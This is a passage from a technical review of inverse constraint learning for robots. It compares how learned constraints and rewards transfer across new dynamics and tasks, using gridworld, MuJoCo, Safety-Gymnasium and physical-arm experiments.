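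Their worked example has the same structure, on a grid of two columns and five rows with a discount factor of 0.7. The goal gives a reward of 10, and a forbidden cell lies on the direct path. With a correction of −3 on that cell, going straight up is worth 1.9 and stepping aside is worth 2.4, so the policy steps aside. They then raise the goal's reward to 20 and make movement in some cells unreliable. Going up is now worth 6.8 and stepping aside 4.0, so the policy crosses the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward alone would have been enough to cause this, because stepping aside would be worth only 4.8 without the unreliable cells.

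By the general theorem, a correction becomes unsafe if the change of environment raises the long-run value of a forbidden action, relative to every alternative, by more than the margin the correction had put between them. In the example, that margin was 0.5. The method doesn't ensure a wide margin, because a correction counts as correct if it makes the demonstrator's choice the best one, however narrowly.

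### What the ban guarantees, and its price

Yue and colleagues prove that, for hard constraints, a learned cost function keeps the new policy from taking certain forbidden actions, whatever the new reward. The guarantee covers actions that would have earned more than the demonstrator's choice in the source environment and would again earn more in the target environment. The reasoning is the same as for the driver's unused shortcut.

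This guarantee does not cover forbidden actions that were unattractive in the source environment, like the farm tracks in the station example. If a new task makes those actions attractive, storing the learned rule as a ban does not help. The guarantee also covers only safety, so a constraint learned from a car with weak brakes can satisfy it and still make a car with strong brakes far too cautious.

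Learning a ban also takes more data than learning a correction, according to their analysis. For a given accuracy, the number of samples that guarantees success grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ for the correction and with $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ for the cost function, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The two differ by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 at $\gamma=0.7$, 100 at 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. The difference arises because learning the cost function requires estimating how much each unused action would have earned before determining whether it must be forbidden. Both figures are upper bounds for a scheme that samples every state and action equally often, so the true gap could be much smaller.

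### The source-to-target experiments

Yue and colleagues tested both options, corrections and cost functions, on four 7-by-7 gridworlds. In the source environments, the reward for reaching the goal was 1 and the agent moved at random 5% of the time. In the target environments, the goal rewards were 2, 7, 7 and 15, and the agent moved at random 10% of the time. The corrections converged faster in the source environments. In the target environments, the corrections led to policies that entered forbidden cells, while the cost functions led to policies whose costs fell to zero and whose rewards approached the demonstrator's.

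They also compared the correction and the cost function on a simulated two-legged running robot that must not enter a region behind its starting point. The target environment multiplied the reward by only 1.1 and added noise to the robot's observations. Again the correction learned faster at first but failed to prevent violations after the move, while the cost function did better. The change in reward was much smaller than in the gridworlds, so the weakness can also appear under smaller changes. But the noise changed at the same time, and each result rests on three training runs.

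With soft constraints, the ban loses part of its advantage. In one gridworld, Yue and colleagues raised the goal's reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and left the dynamics unchanged. The correction was safe up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6 onwards, while the cost function was safe throughout. A change in dynamics can make the cost function fail too. Suppose a forbidden cell has a true cost of 1, the learned cost is 0.85 and the limit, after discounting, is 0.8. Both costs rule out the direct path, so the error makes no difference. In a new environment, the agent reaches the cell on only 90% of attempts. The learned cost of the path falls to 0.765, which is within the limit, so the new policy takes the path. Its true cost is 0.9, so the policy violates the constraint.

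### How far the two claims conflict

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they intend different uses for the learned function. Yue and colleagues freeze the correction and add it to the new reward. Hugessen and colleagues propose to learn the function as a correction, then impose it as a constraint in the new environment with a new multiplier. In the shortcut example, the learned cost is 2 and the shortcut's advantage has grown to 5. With the old multiplier of 1, the policy takes the shortcut. Training under a constraint would raise the multiplier above 2.5, so the penalty would exceed the shortcut's advantage and the policy would avoid it.

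Both theorems can therefore be true, and the failure that Yue and colleagues prove does not apply to this proposal. Their experiments do not test it either. They compare a function learned and used as a correction with one learned as a cost and used as a constraint. When the first does worse, the cause may be how it was learned or how it was used. Imposing the learned corrections as constraints in the same target environments would separate the two explanations.

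One difficulty with the proposal is that a constraint needs a limit, which a learned correction doesn't provide. Suppose the learned penalty is 2 on the forbidden shortcut and 0.1 on each of ten stretches of the permitted road. The small penalties hardly matter when used as a correction, but as a hard constraint with a limit of zero, they ban the permitted road. A limit of 1.5 allows the road, which totals 1, and still bans the shortcut. But if a new task needs twenty stretches of road, the total rises to 2 and the road is banned again. Hugessen and colleagues reduce the risk by pushing the learned cost towards zero wherever the demonstrator went, but a new task may lead elsewhere.

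*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) had earlier explained why a frozen correction can fail in a new environment. The paper studies the reverse of constraint learning, in which the observer knows the constraint and infers the reward. If the demonstrator's policy includes some randomness, as in the maximum-entropy model, obeying a constraint is equivalent to maximising the reward minus a suitably weighted cost. But the right weight depends on the reward, the dynamics and the limit on the cost, so a weight that is right in one environment may be wrong in another.

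In a small example of theirs, a demonstrator chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2. Without constraints, it would take the better one 88% of the time, but a rule caps this at 75%, so it takes that action exactly 75% of the time. An observer who does not know about the cap infers that the actions differ by 1.1. An observer who does know can infer only that they differ by at least 1.1, since any larger difference would produce the same behaviour. If someone then lifts the cap, the first observer wrongly expects the behaviour to stay the same.

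They also ran this comparison on a 36-cell grid with two restricted areas, then removed the restrictions. A method that ignored the constraints and could assign a separate reward to every cell fell short of the best possible score by 0.01 before the change and 0.59 after it. For a version that could place rewards only along the edge of the grid, the shortfall was 0.10 before and 0.29 after. Methods that took the constraints into account fell short by less than 0.002 after the change with either kind of reward. So among the methods that ignored the constraints, the one that fitted the source environment better transferred worse. This is one comparison on one grid, but it is another reason not to treat a good fit as a sign of transfer.

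### One demonstrator, several dynamics

Even without constraints, one demonstrator in one environment cannot reveal the whole reward. Suppose the reward gains a bonus of 5 for entering a tunnel and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. Ignoring discounting, every route through the tunnel has the same total as before, so behaviour stays the same and no observer could detect the difference. Researchers call such changes potential shaping. A learned reward attaches the bonus and the penalty to particular actions in particular places. If the dynamics change so that those actions lead somewhere else, the two amounts no longer cancel and behaviour changes.

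Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in the 2023 paper that learned rewards carry over to every nearby set of dynamics and every limit only if the data determine the reward up to a constant added at every step. If the reward can be any function of state and action, one demonstrator is never enough to determine it this closely. A designer can remove the ambiguity by restricting which rewards are possible, as the edge-only version did, but this works only if the restriction still allows the true reward.

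The alternative is to observe demonstrators who share a reward but act under different dynamics. Earlier theory gave a yes-or-no test for whether two sets of dynamics differ enough, assuming the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that passing this test is not enough when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations. Their counterexample has two states, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the demonstrators' actions barely affect which state comes next. Their behaviour therefore reveals so little about the reward that even its exact opposite fits both demonstrators nearly perfectly, although the pair passes the test. In a new environment where actions matter, a policy trained on that reversed reward leaves the rewarded state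 whenever it can.

They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. For each set of dynamics, the undetectable changes to the reward form a flat space, like a plane, and the angles between two such spaces measure how different the dynamics are. If the learned reward explains each of two demonstrators to within $\hat\varepsilon$, then in any new environment the policy trained on it falls short by at most

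$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\theta_2$ is the second-smallest of these angles (the smallest is always zero) and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times worse. The constants can make the bound enormous: for the usual entropy bonus it grows exponentially with how far ahead the demonstrator plans. A single demonstrator gives a weaker guarantee, which covers only dynamics close to the original ones.

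In a gridworld experiment, one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the learned reward was tested under a south wind or with the controls swapped. As predicted, transfer improved as the wind grew stronger and the two demonstrators' environments became more different. The experiment used between a thousand and a million demonstrations, far more than a robotics laboratory could collect from people.

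Yue and colleagues adapt the single-demonstrator result to learned cost functions. Their proof bounds the error in the target environment by

$$\frac{\big(d\,\sin\theta_{\max}+\sqrt{2\varepsilon_1/\sigma}\,\big)^2}{2\eta}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the learned and the true cost, $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between the old and new dynamics, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the error that the learned cost would already cause with the new reward under the old dynamics. A learned constraint gives near-optimal behaviour if the dynamics change little and the learned cost was already nearly right for the new reward. The theorem also requires the true constraint to be the same in both environments and every policy to visit every permitted state occasionally. Its practical use is limited because calculating $d$ and $\varepsilon_1$ requires knowing the true cost, in which case there is no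 need to learn it.

The angle between dynamics is easier to obtain, since it needs only a model of each environment, and it suggests choosing demonstrations deliberately. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) does this for rewards. Its algorithm first requests demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then under whichever set should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. It learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. This could suit a laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or friction but has to pay a skilled operator for every demonstration. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

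None of these multi-demonstrator guarantees extends directly to constraints, because they assume that all the demonstrators maximise the same reward. Two demonstrators who obey the same rule under different dynamics can have different corrected rewards, since the weight on the cost can differ between their environments.

For constraints, Qadri and colleagues suggest a simpler approach as future work: learn one constraint for each set of dynamics and forbid only the states that all of them forbid. Every tube contains the failure set, so their overlap does too, and the overlap shrinks towards the failure set as the demonstrators become more varied. With the two cars from the braking example, the overlap at 10 m/s is the strong-braked car's 5 m, so the weak-braked car's data add nothing. A car that brakes at 20 m/s² would reduce it to 2.5 m. Adding a demonstrator shrinks the overlap only when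 it can escape from states where the others cannot. Unlike true tubes, learned constraints also have gaps. If one constraint misses part of the wall, the overlap misses it too, even if all the others cover it.

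## Experiments with simulated robots

The proofs assume perfect solvers and unlimited demonstrations, which experiments on simulated robots don't have. Most of these experiments run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how jointed bodies move and collide. In nearly all of them, researchers learned a constraint on one robot and tested it on the same robot doing the same task.

### Five bodies, one kind of limit

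Liu and colleagues built the simulated-robot half of their benchmark by adding a limit on the robot's x-coordinate to five MuJoCo tasks. The two-legged Half-Cheetah and Walker and the four-legged Ant earn reward for the distance they cover. All three run backward more easily than forward, so their limit is behind them, at x = −3. Swimmer, a chain of links that wriggles forward, must stay below x = 0.5. In Biased Pendulum, a cart balances a pole and earns more on the left, but it must not go further left than x = −0.015. Liu and colleagues chose the limits by trial, so that a robot trained without them would break them.

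They kept only the trained demonstrators' runs that obeyed the limit, then compared four methods. A plain classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's own runs, and its output serves as the constraint. The penalty method trains a similar network but adds the logarithm of its output to the reward, so it learns a reward correction. The maximum-entropy method is the training loop of Anwar and colleagues.

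Liu and colleagues' own variational method replaces the network's single number for each state and action with a probability distribution between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The network outputs two values, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that set the distribution's shape. When both are 1, the distribution is flat, which represents complete uncertainty. When $\alpha$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 1, nearly all of the distribution lies close to 1, and its mean is 0.95. The robot has to satisfy constraints sampled from this distribution, so it tends to avoid states that might be forbidden.

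The table gives the share of 100 test runs in which the trained robot broke the true limit at least once.

| Robot | Numbers in the state | Limit | Classifier | Penalty | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 18 | x ≥ −3 | 47% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 113 | x ≥ −3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Biased Pendulum | 4 | x ≥ −0.015 | 58% | 100% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 18 | x ≥ −3 | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
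| Swimmer | 10 | x ≤ 0.5 | 84% | 42% | 88% | 59% |

No method did best in every environment. The variational method had the highest feasible reward on Half-Cheetah, Ant and the pendulum, but on Swimmer the penalty method collected three times as much feasible reward (578 against 191) and broke the limit less often. On the pendulum, the penalty method broke the limit in every run.

The size of the state does not explain these results. No method broke the limit in more than 2% of runs on Ant, which has by far the largest state, while even the best method failed in 39% on the pendulum, which has the smallest. One likely reason is that the rule concerns a single coordinate, so most of Ant's other 112 numbers are irrelevant to it. The pendulum's cart has to keep moving to balance the pole, has almost no room on its left, and earns more reward for going there. If this is right, the difficulty depends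 on how strongly the reward favors crossing the limit and how precisely the robot can stop.

Ant's low violation rates are also weak evidence that the methods learned the limit at x = −3, because an Ant that always runs forward never crosses it. A network that had learned to forbid all backward running would have a 0% violation rate, but it would be useless for a task that starts with two steps back.

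### Demonstrators that break the rule, and noisy dynamics

Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm cannot learn a rule that even one demonstration breaks. Neural networks are more tolerant of violations, because their training compares how often the demonstrator and the policy visit a state. If the demonstrator occasionally goes beyond x = −3 but the policy goes there constantly, training still pushes the network to mark the area as forbidden.

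Liu and colleagues tested this tolerance on Half-Cheetah by making the demonstrator take some random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. As that share rose, the learned policies broke the limit more often and collected less feasible reward. Performance fell most for the classifier and the penalty method. It fell least for the maximum-entropy method, but that method also got sharply worse at 80%. A demonstration counted as containing a violation if at least one step broke the limit, so the share of violating steps may have been much smaller.

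Another test added random noise of size 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 to the robot's state at every step. The methods worked at the two lower levels and began to fail at 0.1. Moderate noise helped the classifier and the maximum-entropy method, because it led them to learn stricter constraints, which the robot broke less often. The noise was present during learning, so this test measures learning under noise rather than transfer.

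### A simpler method on the same tasks

Hugessen and colleagues claim that constraint learning does not need the search over the Lagrange multiplier, and they tested this on the same five tasks. They compared two versions of ordinary IRL, adapted to learn a correction to the known reward, with the benchmark's penalty and maximum-entropy methods. They trained each method five times per robot, using different random seeds, and each IRL run lasted five million steps.

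The basic version clips the learned cost to a fixed range. Averaged over the five robots, it broke the limits less often than the maximum-entropy method, a statistically significant difference on three of four summary statistics. Its feasible reward was also generally higher, though not always significantly.

The improved version adds three changes:

- Instead of clipping, it pushes the learned cost towards zero on the demonstrator's own states and leaves it free to grow elsewhere.
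- It uses separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, because the reward stays fixed during training while the learned cost keeps changing.
- It periodically resets the last layer of some networks, so that habits from early training, when the policy was still chasing reward without any constraint, do not persist.

This version collected significantly more feasible reward than the maximum-entropy method on all four statistics, and broke the limits significantly less often on three of them. Most of the gain came from the first change. Separate networks and resets had little effect on their own but helped slightly in combination.

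Part of the advantage may come from the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than from how the method handles constraints, because Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with a newer algorithm than the one in the benchmark's code. They tried to rebuild the maximum-entropy method on the newer algorithm, but it performed worse than the original, so they could not make a like-for-like comparison. They conclude only that IRL can be competitive. The result is still useful because their method needed only one setting tuned per robot, while the older methods use many.

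Results also varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. On two of the five robots, the uncertainty ranges of the IRL versions and the maximum-entropy method overlapped for both reward and violations. Results for the same method also differ between the two papers. Hugessen and colleagues ran the benchmark's own code for the maximum-entropy method on Half-Cheetah demonstrations of which 20%, 50% or 80% contained violations, and measured a violation rate close to zero each time. In the table above, the same method on the same robot has a rate of 40% after learning from clean demonstrations. Part of this gap may come from the way Hugessen and colleagues average their results, since they leave out the highest and lowest quarter and so would exclude one bad run in five. Either way, ranking methods from a single table like this is not very reliable.

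### Scattered hazards and human demonstrators

A limit on one coordinate is about the simplest rule a robot could have. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, instead used four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with built-in hazards. People, rather than a trained program, gave the demonstrations. They steered the robots by keyboard and recorded 40 demonstrations per task without any violations.

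The researchers who developed SafeQIL tested it alongside the benchmark's maximum-entropy and variational methods. Each cell in the table gives the reward per episode followed by the simulator's safety cost, averaged over three training runs. The column without a constraint shows results for a robot trained on the reward alone.

| Task | Human | No constraint | Variational | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
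| Reach goals among obstacles | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Drive in a circle between boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Push an object with a car | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 |

On the circle task, where the only hazards are boundaries like those in the MuJoCo benchmark, the variational method cut the cost by 98% and matched the human's reward. Among scattered obstacles, it had no visible effect. Its cost was 63, about the same as the 57 its underlying training algorithm had without any constraint. On the two car tasks, it reduced the cost, but its reward was negative, so the robot was no longer doing the task. The method's good benchmark results carried over only to the task that resembled the benchmark.

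Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute part of the trouble to how existing methods score a whole trajectory. In the benchmark's formulation, the cost of a trajectory is

$$c(\tau)=1-\prod_{t}\phi(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\phi$ is the network's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a step is allowed. The multiplication makes the score depend heavily on length. If every step has an estimate of 0.99, a 20-step walk across a gridworld has a cost of 0.18. A 1,000-step robot run with the same estimates has a cost of 0.99996, so the method treats it as almost certainly forbidden. A network can thus be accurate enough for a gridworld and far too pessimistic for a robot. A single doubtful step can also condemn a whole run, which gives the robot no reason to return to safety afterwards.

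SafeQIL avoids the product by working one step at a time. The robot receives the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty in all others. The method also caps the value of those other states at that of a similar demonstrated state, which makes it worthwhile for the robot to return to states like those in the demonstrations.

SafeQIL had a lower cost than the unconstrained robot on every task, but its advantage over the other methods was modest. On the button task, its cost of 70 had a standard deviation of 73 over the three runs, and its reward was negative. On the object-pushing task, plain imitation earned slightly more reward (0.8) at a higher cost (88). No method came near the human's zero cost except on the circle task. Papadopoulos and Vouros also tuned all the learning methods for the best balance of reward and true cost, which requires information a real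 user would lack. SafeQIL trains a policy without recovering a constraint, so it produces nothing that another robot could reuse.

### Learning without watching violations

A policy can break the rule during training. This is harmless in a simulator but would be dangerous on real hardware, so Zhang and colleagues use only recordings of safe behaviour.

The method first fits a model of the robot's dynamics to the demonstrations. It then takes short stretches of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly, and uses the model to predict what would have happened. If the demonstrator earned as much reward as the rule allows, any alternative that earns more must break the rule somewhere, as the driver's unused shortcut did. The method also adds an estimate of the reward earned after the stretch ends, to rule out alternatives that gain a little now but lose more later.

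A higher-reward alternative must contain at least one forbidden step, but the method raises the average learned cost of all its steps. It can therefore wrongly penalize permitted states along the way, and the training does not correct this. Zhang and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that, in their tests, a large share of the states along such alternatives were forbidden.

ICSDICE, an earlier method, also learns from recordings but needs some that may contain violations. On five MuJoCo tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the new method had between 35% and 97% fewer violating steps than ICSDICE. On an Ant task, it had 2.8 violating steps compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE, but its reward was also lower, at 1,130 compared with 1,257. On the task with Ant's position limit, it had 15 violating steps compared with 82, and its reward was slightly higher. The new method learned these constraints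 from 50,000 recorded steps, whereas ICSDICE had the same 50,000 and another 200,000 from worse policies. The violation figures count time steps, so they are not comparable with the benchmark's violation rates.

The same paper shows how much it helps when a designer specifies the form of the rule. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues specified that the rule was a limit on one known quantity, so the method only had to estimate the number. From a single demonstration, it put Half-Cheetah's limit at −2.98, close to the true value of −3, and a quadcopter's at 64, which is exactly right. For Ant, the estimate was −2.05, which would make the robot stop almost a metre early. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that were further from optimal. Given the same information, ICSDICE put Ant's limit at −3.99, almost a metre too far, even though it had more data.

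### When momentum matters

A robot that can stop almost at once has a backward reachable tube close to its failure set, and most of the position limits above fall into this easy case. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai included systems that cannot stop at once. They used the learned constraint to train a safety filter, a program that checks each planned action and changes it as little as necessary to keep the system safe. Such filters are usually trained on correct labels of which states are safe. Yang and Sibai took the labels from the learned constraint instead, and compared the resulting filter with one trained on correct labels.

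Learned labels worked nearly as well as correct ones for three simple systems. A point robot that can stop at any time had no collisions using either kind of label, and reached its goal in 81% of runs with learned labels and 86% with correct ones. With learned labels, an inverted pendulum had a collision rate of 0.2% and a Dubins car had a rate of 1.8%.

The quadrotor task was harder. The quadrotor starts tilted by about 70 degrees at a height of 2 and has to right itself before it hits the ground. It crashed in 1.5% of runs with correct labels and 17.1% with learned labels. Some of the difference came from a shortcut that searched a coarse grid of actions to save time during training. Without the shortcut, the crash rate with learned labels was 9.3%. The remaining difference is probably because 60 demonstrations cover few of the combinations of height, tilt, speed and spin that determine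 whether a falling quadrotor can recover, even though the failure set is just the ground. Two earlier methods for building filters from demonstrations did much worse, with crash rates of 66% and 75%.

The quadrotor's state has six numbers and Ant's has 113, which is further evidence that the size of the state is a poor predictor of how hard a constraint is to learn.

### Another body, another task

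Anwar and colleagues ran the clearest early test of re-use. Their four-legged robot, Ant, again had the true rule x ≥ −3. A copy of Ant with two disabled legs had the same reward and rule. A simpler robot, Point, earned reward for circling the origin counter-clockwise at a distance of 10. About 40% of that circle lies where x < −3, so Point could not complete it without breaking the rule.

Anwar and colleagues plot violations per time step as curves and do not list rates. In both target environments, robots trained under the constraint from their method did as well as a demonstrator. The penalty method, a baseline, had matched their method on Ant, but its constraint was too strict for the new robots.

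The benchmark results did not predict how well the constraints would transfer to a new robot. On Half-Cheetah, the penalty method had no violations, compared with 40% for the maximum-entropy method, and it collected more feasible reward, but its constraint was useless on the new robot.

A likely explanation is the way the penalty method trains its network. Once the policy behaves like the demonstrator, the network can no longer distinguish the two, and its best output is 0.5 everywhere they go. This is harmless when the output is used to correct the reward, because it adds the logarithm of 0.5, about −0.69, to every step's reward, which doesn't change how behaviours rank if all runs are equally long. But Anwar and colleagues imposed the same network as a constraint on the new robots, with a cost of one minus its output. Every permitted step then had a cost of 0.5, far above the tiny limit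 on total cost, so the constraint forbade nearly everything.

The penalty baseline's failure is also relevant to the proposal by Hugessen and colleagues to learn a correction and impose it as a constraint later, because the baseline does exactly that. Unlike the baseline, their improved version pushes the cost towards zero on the demonstrator's states as a safeguard, but they tested it only in the environments where it had learned.

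The success with the Point robot also required changing the constraint's inputs. Point has no legs, so most of Ant's 113 numbers mean nothing for it. Anwar and colleagues therefore retrained the constraint for this test using only Ant's two position coordinates. A network with only those inputs cannot base the constraint on a posture that Ant adopts when it runs backward, rather than on whether the robot is beyond x = −3. Qadri and colleagues point out that the usual argument that IRL rewards transfer well often assumes that the reward depends on features unrelated to the robot's dynamics. Position is such a feature, but the designer has to know beforehand that the rule is about position.

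### Learning from several tasks at once

A robot doing one task rarely visits everywhere it could safely go, so a constraint learned from that task tends to forbid the safe areas it didn't visit. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by learning one constraint from several tasks that share a rule and dynamics but have different known rewards. A safe area missing from one task's demonstrations is likely to appear in another's. The method trains a separate policy for each task and looks for a constraint that separates all the policies from all the demonstrators.

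One experiment tested constraint learning with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted as a violation, and the learner was never told which steps counted. The ten tasks started in two areas on the left and ended in different cells on the right. Given demonstrations of only one task, the learner inferred walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Given demonstrations of all ten, it recovered the maze approximately, and its policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violations on every task.

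Pooling the data was essential. Kim and colleagues also learned ten constraints separately and combined them by taking the average or the maximum at each point, but neither method gave a usable map. The maximum was bound to be too strict, because it forbids whatever any of the ten constraints forbids. Kim and colleagues did not include the minimum in this comparison, which would forbid only what every constraint forbids, as Qadri and colleagues propose.

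The maze experiment shows that a constraint learned from one task can fail on others. It didn't test whether a constraint learned from ten tasks works on a new one. Kim and colleagues offer two theoretical arguments for expecting it to. One gives conditions for identifying the constraint exactly, but these are very demanding. There must be a distinct demonstrated policy for every combination of state and action, which comes to 196 policies for a 7-by-7 grid with four moves, and the constraint must keep each of those demonstrators from getting a higher reward.

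The other argument does not require exact recovery, which Kim and colleagues call a red herring for realistic problems. If two constraints differ only in places where no robot has a reason to go, the difference does no harm. They assume that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed population, and prove that a constraint learned from enough tasks will, on average, keep a robot about as safe as the demonstrators on new tasks from that population. The required number of tasks grows with the square of the episode length divided by the accuracy, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

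This is a reasonable position for a kitchen robot that will keep doing kitchen chores. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to reuse a constraint for a new kind of task, since that task is outside the population. An average over tasks can also hide a serious failure on one of them.

Their single-task experiments show that a learned policy can perform well even when the learned constraint is wrong. In one, Ant had to stay below a speed of 0.75, and in another it had to stay on one side of a slanted line. The network recovered both rules when it was restricted to a linear function of the relevant quantity. Kim and colleagues then added random noise to the demonstrators' actions. The learned policies were as safe as the noisy demonstrators and earned more reward, but the learned constraints no longer matched the true ones.

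More variety among demonstrators helps only if it takes them to new places. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) mixed demonstrators who prefer grass with others who prefer rocks on a 6-by-6 grid. The method correctly identified the water as forbidden, but it also classified several harmless cells as forbidden, because both groups had the same start and goal and neither had passed through those cells.

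### New dynamics

In theory, changing the dynamics while keeping the task the same is the most dangerous change, and it is easiest to test in simulation. Yue and colleagues tested it on their gridworlds, and Anwar and colleagues tested it with a damaged Ant, though their rule concerns position and the robot is slow enough to stop. *ILCL* (2025) is another example, with results for constraints moved to newly generated environments. In most other experiments with simulated robots, researchers tested the constraint in the same environment where they had learned it.

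In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied reward learning when the demonstrator and the learner have different dynamics from the start, as when a person demonstrates a task for a robot with weaker motors. They proved a limit on how much performance the learner can lose, which depends on the distance between the two sets of dynamics. They also adapted maximum-entropy IRL using ideas from robust reinforcement learning, which prepares a policy for worse dynamics than those it trains on. In experiments on small discrete problems and continuous ones, the adapted version performed more stably than the standard one when the dynamics differed. A similar approach might work for learning constraints, but they did not test this.

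Constraint learning could borrow the test design of *ConTraIRL* (2026), which varies the dynamics and goals of four MuJoCo robots independently, trains on several combinations, and measures the true reward on combinations left out of training. These results can show whether a method fails when the body changes, when the task changes, or only when both change. Anwar and colleagues' Point robot had both a new body and a new task, so if the constraint had failed there, the experiment could not have shown which change was responsible.

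## Trials on physical robots

In a simulator, it is easy to vary a robot's body and its task separately. On hardware, somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt, and most research teams have only checked whether a learned constraint works at all. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang and colleagues had a robot arm carry a tray and follow a wall. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park had an arm insert pegs into tilted holes. A blog post called *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* describes a small robot car driving around a loop.

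Two further studies help to explain why learned constraints can fail on hardware, although neither learned constraints from demonstrations. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) taught an arm to pick up a cube. In *Beyond the End-Effector*, Huang, Seita and Bıyık (2026) had two arms push, press and lift things while the gripper was in use for another task.

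| Task | Learned in simulation | Trained on the robot | Sensing aids | Attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a tray | Nothing | The demonstrator (6 hours), then the learning method (2 hours) | Camera tracking the tray and object; motorised reset | No number |
| Following a wall | Constraint and policy | Nothing | None described | No number |
| Inserting a peg | Constraint | A new policy for each tilt (4 hours) | Depth camera; printed markers on gripper, peg and hole | Three tilts, no number of attempts |
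| Driving in a lane | Constraint and policy | Nothing | None described | "A few successful turns" |
| Picking up a cube | Reward and policy | Nothing | Cube position given as coordinates; three fixed starting places | No number |
| Whole-arm contact | Nothing | Nothing; the motion came from recordings of human hands | Two calibrated depth cameras | 10 per task and condition |

Only Huang and colleagues report how many attempts they made, and their constraints came from a written task description.

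### Rules that depend on what happened before

The constraints in the earlier experiments forbid a state or an action whenever it occurs. Other rules depend on history. For example, a robot might have to stay out of a blue area until it has visited a green one. A cost function that depends only on the current position can't express this rule, because the same position is forbidden at first and allowed later.

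*ILCL* learns rules of this kind as formulas in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary conditions. Each condition compares one measured quantity with a threshold, such as "the distance to the red area is above 0.2". The method alternates between finding a formula and training a policy to obey it.

A genetic algorithm searches for the formula. It starts with many simple formulas, swaps parts between them, adds or removes terms, and tunes the thresholds. For the 22 measured quantities of the peg task, a full set of starting formulas would have 4,004 members, so the search uses only some of them. The score of a formula $\varphi$ is

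$$F(\varphi)=\frac{\text{learner's runs that break }\varphi}{\text{all of the learner's runs}}\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every demonstration obeys }\varphi\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A good formula therefore rejects what the learner has done so far and accepts everything the demonstrator did. The search also favors short formulas. As in Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm, the method cannot learn a rule if even one demonstration breaks it.

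To train the policy, the method adds to the robot's state a record of its progress through the rule, such as whether it has already visited the green area. It also spreads the cost of each run equally over all its steps, because a violation may only become clear at the end. After a fixed number of rounds, the method keeps the formula whose policy comes closest to the demonstrator's actions.

Cho and colleagues first tested this on four simulated tasks. Two involved moving among coloured areas, and one involved wiping a surface with enough force. In the fourth, a gripper had to slide a thin peg into a shallow hole. The peg had to stay in contact with the gripper's jaw until it was fully inserted, and with the hole once it tilted past a certain angle. The 100 demonstrations of this task used holes tilted by at most 10°, and the tests used tilts of 45° and 90° in either direction.

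In the unseen environments, the five comparison methods broke the rules in more than 85.9% of episodes, except for an imitation method that broke the wiping rule less often but frequently got stuck at the starting point. The five included the methods of Anwar and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Jang and colleagues, none of which can represent a rule about order. ILCL had the lowest violation rate overall, but it still broke the peg insertion rule in 63.3% of episodes. The violations were small on average, and a single bad step was enough for the whole episode to count as a violation.

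The learned formula seems to have been fairly accurate. In one example, the critical tilt it gave for the peg was 34.68°, and the true value was 34.88°. Among runs that fully obeyed this formula, only 11.2% broke the true rule, so most violations on the peg task probably came from policies that disobeyed the learned formula. Cho and colleagues also partly blame the policy training, which turns the rule into a penalty, so a policy can accept violations in exchange for more reward.

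### From simulation to three tilted holes

Cho and colleagues kept the rule from simulation and trained new policies on a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm. Training each policy took four hours and up to 10,000 steps on the physical arm. A depth camera tracked printed markers on the gripper, the peg and the hole. The arm then inserted the peg into holes tilted at 90°, 60° and −25°. Cho and colleagues report that it kept stable contact throughout.

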